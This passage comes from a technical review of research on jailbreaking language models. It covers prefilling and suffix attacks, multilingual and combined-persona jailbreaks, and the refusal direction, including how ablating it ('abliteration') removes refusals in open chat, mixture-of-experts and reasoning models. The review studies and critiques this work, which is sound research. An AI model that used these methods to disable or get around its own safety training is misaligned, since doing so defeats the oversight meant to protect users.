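The researchers then compared each chat model with its base version, token by token, on the same harmful answers. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities to the next token and grows as those probabilities differ. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. As this pattern predicts, prefilling the start of a harmful answer often led the model to continue it. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time after five prefilled tokens and 57.0% of the time after 40.

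One reason for the pattern is that training rarely shows a model how to stop partway through a harmful reply. People who write example replies don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for replies it writes itself, and once those open with an apology, the model hardly ever starts a harmful reply that it would need to stop.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply. When a model trains on an example reply, the push on the score of the correct next token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that token. If the base model gives an opening apology a probability of 0.01 and each later token of the refusal 0.99, the push is 0.99 on the apology and 0.01 on each later token.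 Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this result for the start of training, assuming that later tokens are almost certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, the later probabilities were nearer 0.5, which would leave about half the maximum push. The effect should therefore make training change the opening more than the rest, but it probably doesn't account for all of the shallowness.

To teach Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after it has started a harmful reply, Qi and colleagues trained it further on replies that start with up to 100 tokens of harmful content and then turn into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

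| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new examples train the model to recover from harmful openings like those used in prefilling, so the near-complete protection against prefilling is unsurprising. The partial protection against suffixes is better evidence, because the training included no suffixes. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, and a model that can recover from such an opening should resist the attack better. But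 half of the safety examples were plain refusals with no harmful opening, so some of the gain may have come from extra ordinary refusal training.

A separate experiment protected the opening tokens of replies instead of deepening the refusal. Further training on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. With a penalty that mainly limited changes to the first five tokens, the same examples raised the rate only to 4.6%. Much of the model's safety evidently depended on how its replies began.

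Later work has found that extending the protected opening of a reply is not enough on its own. Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal and had the model continue from there. The model often continued the harmful passage, even after a long stretch of refusing. They attribute this to a general tendency to continue whatever the latest text has started, wherever in the reply it occurs. Like prefilling, the attack requires control over the model's own reply, so it isn't a jailbreak in the narrow sense.

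Training can also change this tendency. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged version of preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, to suppress unsafe text far into the response. Across three models, suppression between tokens 20 and 100 averaged 9.0, against 3.3 for the standard method. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned. Its remedy has the model write an assessment and a decision before the reply, and most of the change from training then occurs in that opening text. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, so a small part of the output still has a large effect on the reply's safety.

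Models can also detect harm late in a reply, where, on Qi and colleagues' account, safety training affects the output least. *Any-Depth Alignment* used probes to read harm from assistant-turn tokens inserted mid-reply, and found that the separation between harmful and harmless content grew as the reply went on. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) judges that the evidence fits the shallow hypothesis in selected models and settings, but warns against concluding that training after pretraining changes only a model's style.

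### Combined attacks and scarce languages

Safety training that covers known attacks one by one may miss combinations of them. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose training rewards reasoning explicitly about safety before answering. They combined a comparison presented as teaching material, an expert persona, and a demand that the model assess its own answer. The comparison alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and all three together 71.4%.

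Those percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each of seven kinds of harm, but their breakdown counts the kinds of harm in which an attack succeeded, so 14.3% is one of seven and 71.4% is five of seven. The breakdown gives no rates for the persona or the self-assessment alone, so it doesn't establish that the model resisted each one separately.

Shida and colleagues attribute the result to overload, in which extra tasks use up reasoning the model would otherwise use for safety, but they did not test this directly. Adding the persona to the other two elements made no difference, which does not fit well with the idea that more load makes a jailbreak more likely to succeed. A good test would add an equally demanding but irrelevant task. The teaching frame also gives the model a reason to help, so competing objectives could explain the result as well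 as a combination missing from the training data could.

Translation offers a cleaner test of mismatched generalisation, because it can keep a request the same while moving it away from the safety data. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart, in 18 languages. They grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training text exists for each. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya-Expanse, which was built for multilingual use.

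Harmful requests that were simply translated succeeded against Llama about 8% of the time on average in the best-resourced tier of languages, which includes English and Chinese, and over 70% of the time in the two lowest tiers. The script matters too, not just the amount of training text. Llama's refusals had carried over to Hindi in its usual script, where translated requests succeeded 15% of the time, but the same requests written in Latin letters succeeded 99% of the time. Translating only the words that made an English request harmful worked at moderate to high rates in every tier.

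Ifebi and colleagues counted a reply as a success if an automatic judge did not classify it as a refusal. They filtered out incoherent replies by checking features such as language and length, but not whether the reply answered the question. The 100% they report for Yoruba on Llama is therefore an upper limit on how often the model gave harmful help, and it may have barely understood some of the requests. Their figures for Aya in the lowest tier are also inconsistent. They report an average success rate of about 35% under translation in one passage and 95% compliance in another.

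The study's most useful contribution may be its use of linear probes to examine why refusals fail in some languages. In the three better-resourced tiers, probes trained for each language distinguished harmful from harmless requests well, even in languages where the models often complied. Ifebi and colleagues infer that the models represented the harm, but too weakly or in the wrong form to trigger a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell to near chance in the late layers, which suggests that the representation of harm itself had been lost. Mismatched generalisation would then cover two different failures, one in responding to harm and one in recognising it. This evidence comes from reading activations, and the researchers did not repair either step to see whether refusals returned.

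### Sorting attacks by training data

The two failure modes can be hard to match to particular attacks. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, redefine them by the data used in each stage of training. They imagine giving every piece of pretraining text two scores from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness. The preference data, from which the model learns which replies people favour, covers only some combinations of these scores.

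Competing objectives arise where helpful and harmful examples overlap, so that a reply can be both. Mismatched generalisation arises in the part of pretraining that the preference data never covers. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, which arises when the safety data includes too few examples of a harmful request, so that a small disturbance can make the model answer it. A fourth class covers attacks that combine these weaknesses.

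The added category is useful because a request followed by gibberish neither uses an unfamiliar format nor argues for helping. But the boundaries are hard to check, because the difference between thin coverage and no coverage in the safety data is a matter of degree, and developers seldom publish that data. An attack can also fit more than one category. For example, an optimised suffix looks like a small change to a familiar request, but on Qi and colleagues' account it works by making the model likely to begin its reply agreeably, as prefix injection does.

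### The trade-off argument

Better data could in principle fill every gap described so far. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, argue that one kind of vulnerability can't be removed completely without a cost to harmless requests. They treat a prompt as its list of token vectors, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Some small changes to a harmful prompt $X$ alter how harmful the model takes it to be, and others leave that reading alone. Let $\mathcal{U}(X)$ be the set of directions that alter the reading, and let $g(X)$ be the direction in which a small change moves the model fastest from refusing towards answering. What remains of $g$ after removing its part in $\mathcal{U}$ is a refusal-escape direction:

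$$R(X) = g(X) - P_{\mathcal{U}(X)}\, g(X)$$

$P_{\mathcal{U}(X)}$ gives the part of a vector that lies in $\mathcal{U}(X)$. If $g$ is (3, 4) and only the first coordinate affects the reading of harm, then $R$ is (0, 4). An attacker can push along the second coordinate to bring the model closer to answering while it still reads the request as harmful. If $R$ were zero at every harmful prompt, no such push would be possible.

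The argument rests on two main assumptions. The first is that a set like $\mathcal{U}(X)$ exists at each harmful prompt, so that small changes divide cleanly into those that affect the reading of harm and those that don't. The second is that the model's computations are real-analytic, meaning so smooth that their values on any small region determine their values throughout the connected region around it. Removing $R$ exactly from all harmful prompts would determine what the attention and MLP layers do there, and, because of this smoothness, they would behave the same way on nearby harmless prompts. If good answers to those harmless prompts require different behaviour, no setting of the weights can both remove $R$ exactly and give those answers.

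This result only rules out removing refusal-escape directions completely. A model might still have directions too weak for any attacker to use, and Chen and colleagues accept that reducing them below some threshold may be enough. For example, the function $1/(1+e^{-20x})$ is real-analytic, so it can't be exactly zero on the left and one on the right, but it is about 0.000000002 at $x=-1$ and almost 1 at $x=1$, which is the same for practical purposes. Chen and colleagues also consider it likely that harmful and harmless prompts impose different requirements in actual models, but they don't prove it for any. In a model that routes tokens to different sub-networks, the smoothness holds only among inputs that take the same route. Real attackers also choose whole tokens, so a direction in the continuous space may not lead to any prompt that someone can type.

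Chen and colleagues tested the idea on five open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and each of five attacks, they collected 100 requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when jailbroken. They then moved gradually from the plain prompt to the jailbreak. Many outputs already counted as successful jailbreaks within the first 5% of this path. Almost all of the local movement towards answering was along refusal-escape directions.

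The set-up made that finding likely. The researchers' stand-in for $\mathcal{U}$ was the direction that most affected refusal at the plain prompt, so $R$ is zero at that prompt by construction. When they added blank positions to make room for the jailbreak's extra tokens, any influence from those positions automatically counted as a refusal-escape direction. They also studied only successful jailbreaks. They say the work still needs comparisons with failed attempts and harmless rewordings, and tests of whether suppressing these directions stops attacks.

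The experiments therefore illustrate the theory more than they confirm it. They also don't measure the trade-off, since nobody removed the directions and checked what happened to harmless answers. The practical evidence on the trade-off is mixed. Claude v1.3 refused harmless role-play, while Qi and colleagues deepened refusal with little harm to ordinary answers. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must worsen the other.

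### From training to computation

These accounts describe pressures in training, but they don't identify which internal computation fails on a given prompt. Competing objectives suggest that the model detects the harm but something else outweighs it. That could be a component, such as an attention head that promotes continuing the text over refusing, or a change spread across many layers. A mismatch could mean that the model fails to detect the harm, or that it detects the harm but still doesn't refuse, and the reply looks the same in both cases.

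The two failure modes may not correspond to separate mechanisms. A jailbreak vector, the average change in activations that one type of jailbreak produces, can also counter jailbreaks from the other failure mode. Attacks that exploit different gaps in the training data may therefore disrupt the same step when the model runs.

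## The refusal direction

If different jailbreaks disrupt the same step in a model's computation, then refusals of many different requests must depend on that step. Arditi and colleagues first looked for it by trying to trace a circuit of attention heads and neurons that produces refusals. They report in a 2024 blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, that they found the rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request produce the same feature in the residual stream, and that this feature puts the model into a refusing mode. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

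### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. At every layer, and at each template token after the instruction, they averaged the residual stream over the harmful instructions to get a mean $\mu$, and over the harmless ones to get a mean $\nu$. The difference-in-means vector is

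$$r = \mu - \nu$$

and $\hat{r}$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. In two dimensions, a harmful mean of (5, 4) and a harmless mean of (2, 0) give an $r$ of (3, 4) and an $\hat{r}$ of (0.6, 0.8).

Each combination of layer and template token gives one candidate, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160. To choose one, the researchers tried every candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Because generating full replies for each would have been slow, they took the probability $P$ that the first output token would be one that usually opens a refusal, and converted it to log-odds, $\log(P/(1-P))$. The log-odds are 0 when $P$ is 50%, about 4.6 when $P$ is 99%, and about −4.6 when $P$ is 1%.

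They picked the candidate whose ablation lowered the measure most on harmful instructions. Adding it also had to push the average measure above zero on harmless instructions, and ablating it had to leave the model's output on those instructions almost unchanged. They excluded candidates from the last layers, where a direction may stand for a particular output word. Many refusals begin with "I", so ablating a direction that stands for that word could prevent the usual refusal opening regardless of what the model has computed about the request.

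This procedure selects a direction for its effect on refusal, so a strong effect on the validation instructions is expected. The evidence for the direction's effect comes from requests that were not used to select it.

### Adding and ablating

To cause refusals, the researchers added $r$ at the layer it came from, at every token:

$$x' = x + r$$

In the example, an activation of (2, 1) becomes (5, 5). Its score along $\hat{r}$ rises from 2 to 7, slightly above the harmful mean's score of 6.2.

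To prevent refusals, they ablated the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r}^\top x)$$

The term $\hat{r}^\top x$ is the activation's score along $\hat{r}$. For the activation (4, 3), the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. Subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8), or (2.88, 3.84), leaves (1.12, −0.84), which has a score of zero. The researchers repeated this at every token and layer, after both the attention step and the MLP, so if a later component wrote along $\hat{r}$ again, the next ablation removed it.

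In this example, the two means differ only along $r$, so ablation moves both to the same point, (1.28, −0.96). The harmful mean moves 6.2 units and the harmless mean only 1.2. Subtracting $r$ instead would move the harmful mean exactly onto the harmless one, but it would also move the harmless mean to (−1, −4), far from where either kind of request normally lies. In real models, subtraction and ablation bypassed refusal about equally well, but subtraction did more damage to ordinary text, much as the example suggests. On Llama-3 8B's own replies to harmless instructions, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 0.195 before any change, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction.

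### Results on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. The developers of these families had used two kinds of safety training, so the results don't depend on one company's method. Each model received 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Ablating the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals of the harmful requests across the 13 models, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. A weight edit equivalent to the ablation removes refusals permanently without further training, which the researchers take as evidence that safety training in open models is fragile.

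For Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%. The share that a moderation classifier judged safe fell less, from 97% to 15%, because a reply can avoid refusing and still be harmless. When asked how to make a bomb, one ablated model suggested mixing baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt. Another was asked to prove that the Earth is flat and instead explained that it is round.

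The finding that removing one direction could disable refusal across so many models was a larger step than the finding that adding it could cause refusal. Others had already steered models by adding vectors. In 2023, one team added a harmfulness direction to the model Vicuna 13B and raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* therefore calls the result on addition unsurprising.

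A model might also stop refusing because the edit damaged it, so the researchers compared each edited model with its original on standard benchmarks. The table gives the change in percentage points for the largest model of each family and for Qwen 7B, whose mathematics score fell the most. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

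| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | −6.3 | −3.7 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, most of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise. TruthfulQA scores fell for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited version speculated about motives for a cover-up. The direction therefore seems to affect how a model answers a dubious question even when it would not refuse outright.

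The effect of system prompts is the strongest evidence against a simple account. On 159 requests from HarmBench, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with its default one. For Llama-2 70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models, whose rates stayed between about 75% and 84%.

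Llama-2's default system prompt contains explicit safety instructions and Qwen's does not, but this difference alone doesn't seem to explain the gap in their success rates. The edited Qwen 7B still had a success rate of 75.5% when given Llama-2's prompt. Across 12 different system prompts tested on both 7B models, Llama-2's success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen's averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The models evidently differ in how much they respond to system prompts in general.

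Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but the Llama-2 results limit the claim that it is necessary. The edited model could no longer represent the direction, yet with its default system prompt it still gave no harmful answer in more than three quarters of cases. Something else in the model must be able to keep its replies harmless when the system prompt instructs it to.

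### What the direction might represent

The experiments leave open what the models use the direction for besides refusing. The harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused, so the difference between the means combines everything that separates harmful requests from harmless ones with everything that separates a coming refusal from a coming answer. The blog post also reports that the main axis of variation in the activations separated the two sets by itself and, beyond a certain layer, matched the difference in means. A single dominant axis would be expected even if refusal also depended on several smaller signals, because the researchers had assembled two sets that differ mainly in harmfulness. The result is therefore not the strong evidence for one-dimensional refusal that the post takes it to be.

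Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from four chat models and measured it in the corresponding base models. There too, activations pointed along the direction on harmful instructions but not on harmless ones. Safety training therefore probably connected a representation already produced by pretraining to refusal, rather than creating the direction. Since base models are not trained to refuse, that representation is more likely to encode a property of the request, such as harm or danger, than a decision about the reply.

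The wording of the artificial refusals fits this interpretation. When the researchers added the vector to Gemma 7B and asked for three benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous without proper guidance, as one would expect if the vector made the request look harmful. However, a model that has begun to refuse for any reason is likely to continue with a justification of this kind, so the example doesn't show whether the vector represents harmfulness or refusal. Distinguishing the two requires harmful requests that the model answers or harmless requests that it refuses.

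The experiments also don't show how jailbreak prompts work. Deleting the direction from every layer shows that refusal depends on it, but a prompt can only change the tokens, which changes many things in the residual stream at once. A successful jailbreak might lower the score along the refusal direction, or it might leave the score high and make compliance likely by another route. Arditi and colleagues found that one optimised suffix suppressed the direction in their smallest Qwen model, but that result is weak evidence about how role-play or ciphers work.

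### Mixture-of-experts models and newer releases

All 13 models date from 2023 and 2024, and the blog post expressed doubt that the finding would hold for larger models with different training. Mixture-of-experts models have since become more common. In most of these, each layer has a set of small networks, called experts, in place of the single MLP, and a router sends each token to a few of them and weights their outputs. Refusal might then depend on which experts process a harmful request, and a single direction might no longer capture it.

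Subtracting a difference-in-means vector from the residual stream also works as an attack on mixture-of-experts models. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested it on three open models: gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral 8x7B and the small OLMoE. They gave each model 100 harmful requests under three system prompts. The attack succeeded between 65% and 95% of the time, according to a GPT-4o grader that agreed with human raters on 85% of a sample of 750 replies.

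To see where the signal comes from, Marbut and colleagues forced every token through each expert in turn and computed a difference-in-means vector from that expert's output alone. On average, steering with the best single expert achieved 78% of the success rate of full steering. Several experts could each reach a similar rate, so this doesn't mean that one expert holds 78% of the refusal signal. When they had to use the layer and token position that worked best for full steering, the average fell to 54%. Much of the signal at that position presumably came from the attention step or earlier layers, whose output the expert's vector leaves out.

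The system prompt also affected the results. In the fixed-position experiments, steering through the experts recovered 76% of the full effect without a system prompt, but only 46% with one that asked for safe behaviour.

Earlier work had identified "safety experts", to which the router sends harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. Marbut and colleagues found that these experts did not reliably yield effective steering vectors. Consistent with this, *RARE* (2026) found that routing differed far less between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request than between requests on different subjects. The choice of experts seems to depend mostly on a text's subject, so a model can switch between refusing and complying without much change in routing.

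The weight edit has become popular among people who modify open models, who usually call it "abliteration". One of the project's supervisors later counted about 5,000 models with that label on the sharing site Hugging Face. Newer models do not all respond to the edit in the same way. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared several editing methods on recent Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models and on their predecessors. On public test requests, the edited newer model refused significantly more than its edited predecessor in 8 comparisons and significantly less in 6, with no clear difference in 2. The difference-in-means edit did not reduce refusals in Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of requests before the edit and 90.1% after it.

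That failure is the clearest exception so far. Refusal in Gemma 4 may be spread over several directions, or the search may have picked a poor candidate. The study ran the search only once for each of its larger models. Once differences between the unedited models were accounted for, only three of the effects were larger than the variation expected between repeated runs.

### Reasoning models

The models in the original experiments had to begin either a refusal or an answer with their first output token. A reasoning model first writes out its working in a chain of thought, which can run to many paragraphs, and could settle on a refusal at any point in it. There is therefore less reason to expect a single direction at the template tokens to control the outcome.

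Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models. Three are distilled, meaning they were trained on the outputs of a larger model, while gpt-oss-20b was trained through reinforcement learning. To find the refusal direction, the researchers took a pool of harmful and borderline prompts and compared those a model consistently refused with those it consistently answered. This contrast is closer to refusal itself than the earlier one between harmful and harmless requests. They computed one direction from the template tokens after the prompt and another from the chain of thought, then ablated each separately.

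The table gives the range across the two directions. A reply counts as a refusal if it scores below 0.4 on StrongReject, which runs from 0 to 1. The last column covers 24 requests that all four models had always refused.

| Model | Refusals before, 487 requests | Refusals after ablation | Average score after ablation, 24 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4–10.1% | 0.29–0.89 |
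| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9–4.1% | 0.71–0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5–8.5% | 0.50–0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 3.5–7.0% | 0.52–0.56 |

Ablation removed most refusals on the full set, which includes many borderline requests. It worked less well on the 24 requests that every model had refused, which are probably the most clearly harmful. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the method is less reliable than on ordinary chat models. It also did more damage, typically lowering scores on difficult reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30% of their original value.

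Damage to the model also explains part of the lower reliability. With one of the two directions, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish 39.9% of its replies to the 24 requests, and the researchers scored each unfinished reply as zero. The finished replies must then have averaged about 0.94, so with that direction the intervention failed mostly because it damaged the model, not because the model kept refusing.

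*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) applied the original method to another reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, which was less resistant. Ablating the refusal direction produced a 91% attack success rate on harmful requests, and adding the direction left the model answering only 1% of harmless ones. The two studies used different models, requests and graders, so the gap between their results may not reflect a real difference in how the models refuse.

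The chain of thought does have its own influence. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies for each chain. For some prompts, the replies varied widely across chains but agreed almost perfectly within each one. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two opening sentences that restated the same request in nearly the same words led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome emerged more gradually, and the researchers suggest that distilled models may have learned the form of deliberation without all of its function. If so, results from distilled models, which are popular in research because they are small and open, may not apply to models trained by reinforcement learning.

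In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the two influences in the same distilled Llama model. They used 100 harmful requests that the model always refused, steered it away from refusal with a difference-in-means vector, and varied how they handled the chain of thought.

| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | The model's original | 0% |
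| Yes | The model's original | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written afresh during steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

The last row is the most informative because a chain of thought written under steering was enough to get an answer to almost half of the requests, even with no intervention inside the model. Text the model has already written can evidently carry the effect of an earlier change in its activations, much as a prefilled opening does in a chat model. The original chain of thought had the reverse effect and held compliance down to 39%.

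Yang and colleagues infer from the rise to 70% that the original reasoning actively rebuilds the refusal. But their comparison doesn't include a run with the reasoning removed and no steering, so some of the rise could come from the removal alone. A reasoning model might refuse less because it is unused to answering without its usual working.

They also found that the usual way of counting refusals, which is to search replies for stock phrases, works poorly on this model. It caught only 36% of the refusals in a sample of 50 replies that they labelled by hand, so they used a safety classifier instead.

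None of these replications covers a closed frontier model, since outsiders can't read or change its activations. In open models, the basic effect has been replicated with a different architecture and, less cleanly, in reasoning models. The idea that a single vector captures the whole effect has held up less well. In the four reasoning models, the direction from the template tokens and the direction from the chain of thought generally had low cosine similarity, although ablating either one reduced refusals.

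## Whether refusal has one direction or several

When two quite different directions both control refusal, as in those reasoning models, the model might have one control that adds up several signals, so that changing any of them can change whether it refuses. Or it might have several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal on their own. The difference matters for jailbreaks because an attack could stop every kind of refusal by disabling a single shared control, but would have to defeat each mechanism if they were separate.

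### Searching for directions by gradient

The difference-in-means method gives only one vector for each layer and token position, so it can't reveal a second refusal direction in the same place. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for vectors with two properties. The first, monotonic scaling, is that adding more of the vector to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse. The second, surgical ablation, is that removing the vector makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

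The search starts from a random vector and uses gradients to improve it in small steps that reduce an error score. The score has three parts. The first measures how far the model is from answering harmful requests when the vector is removed, and the second measures how far it is from refusing harmless requests when the vector is added. The third measures how much removing the vector changes the model's output on harmless requests. The model's weights stay fixed throughout the search.

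Wollschläger and colleagues tried this on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating the new vectors bypassed refusal about as often as ablating the difference-in-means vectors (80.3% against 79.7% on Llama-3 8B), but did less damage. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark where scores fell most in the original experiments, Gemma 2 2B dropped from 55.8 to 47.8 with the difference-in-means vector and to 51.4 with the new one. Across the models, the new vectors reduced this loss by 40% on average. The original method therefore removes some information that isn't needed for refusal.

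However, the search partly depended on the earlier method. Wollschläger and colleagues produced the answers and refusals it used as targets by ablating or adding the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Cones of refusal directions

They then looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction has both properties. Such a region starts from $N$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, $b_1$ to $b_N$, and includes every mixture

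$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

in which at least one weight is above zero. These mixtures form a cone. With the two basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. The weights can't be negative because adding a negative amount of a refusal vector would weaken refusal. The search trains the basis vectors together with random mixtures of them, so that the directions between the basis vectors also control refusal.

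To test each cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. In the Qwen family, this happened faster in the smaller models, possibly because larger models have more room for perpendicular directions. Each activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest. For Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped considerably beyond four dimensions. The search therefore had some success up to five dimensions, but this doesn't mean that refusal has five mechanisms.

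A cone can also arise in a model that has only one control. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two coordinates of an activation add up to more than 5. A harmful request at (3, 4) has a sum of 7, so the model refuses it. Ablating the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), and ablating (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), so removing either one stops the refusal. A harmless request at (1, 1) has a sum of 2, and adding 4 units of either direction raises it to 6, which causes a refusal. Every non-negative mixture of the two directions also has both effects, so the model has a two-dimensional cone even though it decides using a single sum.

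The same example can explain why larger cones work less well. If five directions contribute equally to a sum of 7, ablating one of them leaves 5.6, and the model still refuses. It can also explain why different directions work on different requests. The model would still refuse a harmful request at (6, 1) after losing the second coordinate, but not after losing the first. Wollschläger and colleagues found signs of such differences in Gemma 2 2B. When they allowed only a few attempts per request, trying several directions from the cone succeeded more often than repeatedly sampling replies with one direction ablated.

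The cones are hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal has several self-sufficient mechanisms. If two mechanisms could each produce a refusal alone, ablating one would leave the other in place and the model would still refuse. Yet ablating a single direction from a cone often stops the refusal. Either the directions contribute to something shared, or removing one also weakens the others.

### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

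Ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the activation's score along the other unchanged at that point in the model, but it can change that score in later layers. Suppose an activation is (4, 1) and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, giving (4, 3). If an experimenter ablates the first coordinate before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1), and the second coordinate is 1 after the layer instead of 3.

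Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each separately while the model processed 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either one reduced the activations' cosine similarity to the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer $l$ in a normal run, and $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ the activation at that layer when the experimenter ablates $v$ throughout the model. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

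$$\cos(x^{(l)}, u) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-v}, u) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-u}, v)$$

In other words, ablating either direction must not change how strongly the other appears in the activations. In practice the independence is only approximate, because the search penalises changes in these similarities without forcing those changes to zero, and it leaves out the last tenth of the layers.

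The search still found several directions that met this condition, each nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of the others. Ablating one of them bypassed refusal far more often than ablating a random vector, although those found later generally had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose steadily as more of these directions were ablated together, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

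Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their evidence supports independent signals, but independent signals can contribute to a single decision. In the example with the sum, neither coordinate needs to affect the other, and ablating both lowers the sum more than ablating one. To tell whether the mechanisms are separate, we need evidence about what each signal does later in the model or which refusals depend on it.

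### Eleven kinds of refusal

Besides refusing harmful requests, models may refuse because they lack a required ability or because the user left out necessary information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy, two concerned the model's abilities, and two concerned unclear or unanswerable requests. The eleventh came from a benchmark of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

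On Gemma, directions computed from different samples of the same kind of request were almost identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more. Directions for different kinds were often far apart. The similarity was only 0.13 between the directions for general harmful requests and incomplete requests, though it was 0.92 between those for crime and hate speech. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain these differences, since every topic appeared in several kinds, and a few, such as politics and health, appeared in all or nearly all of them.

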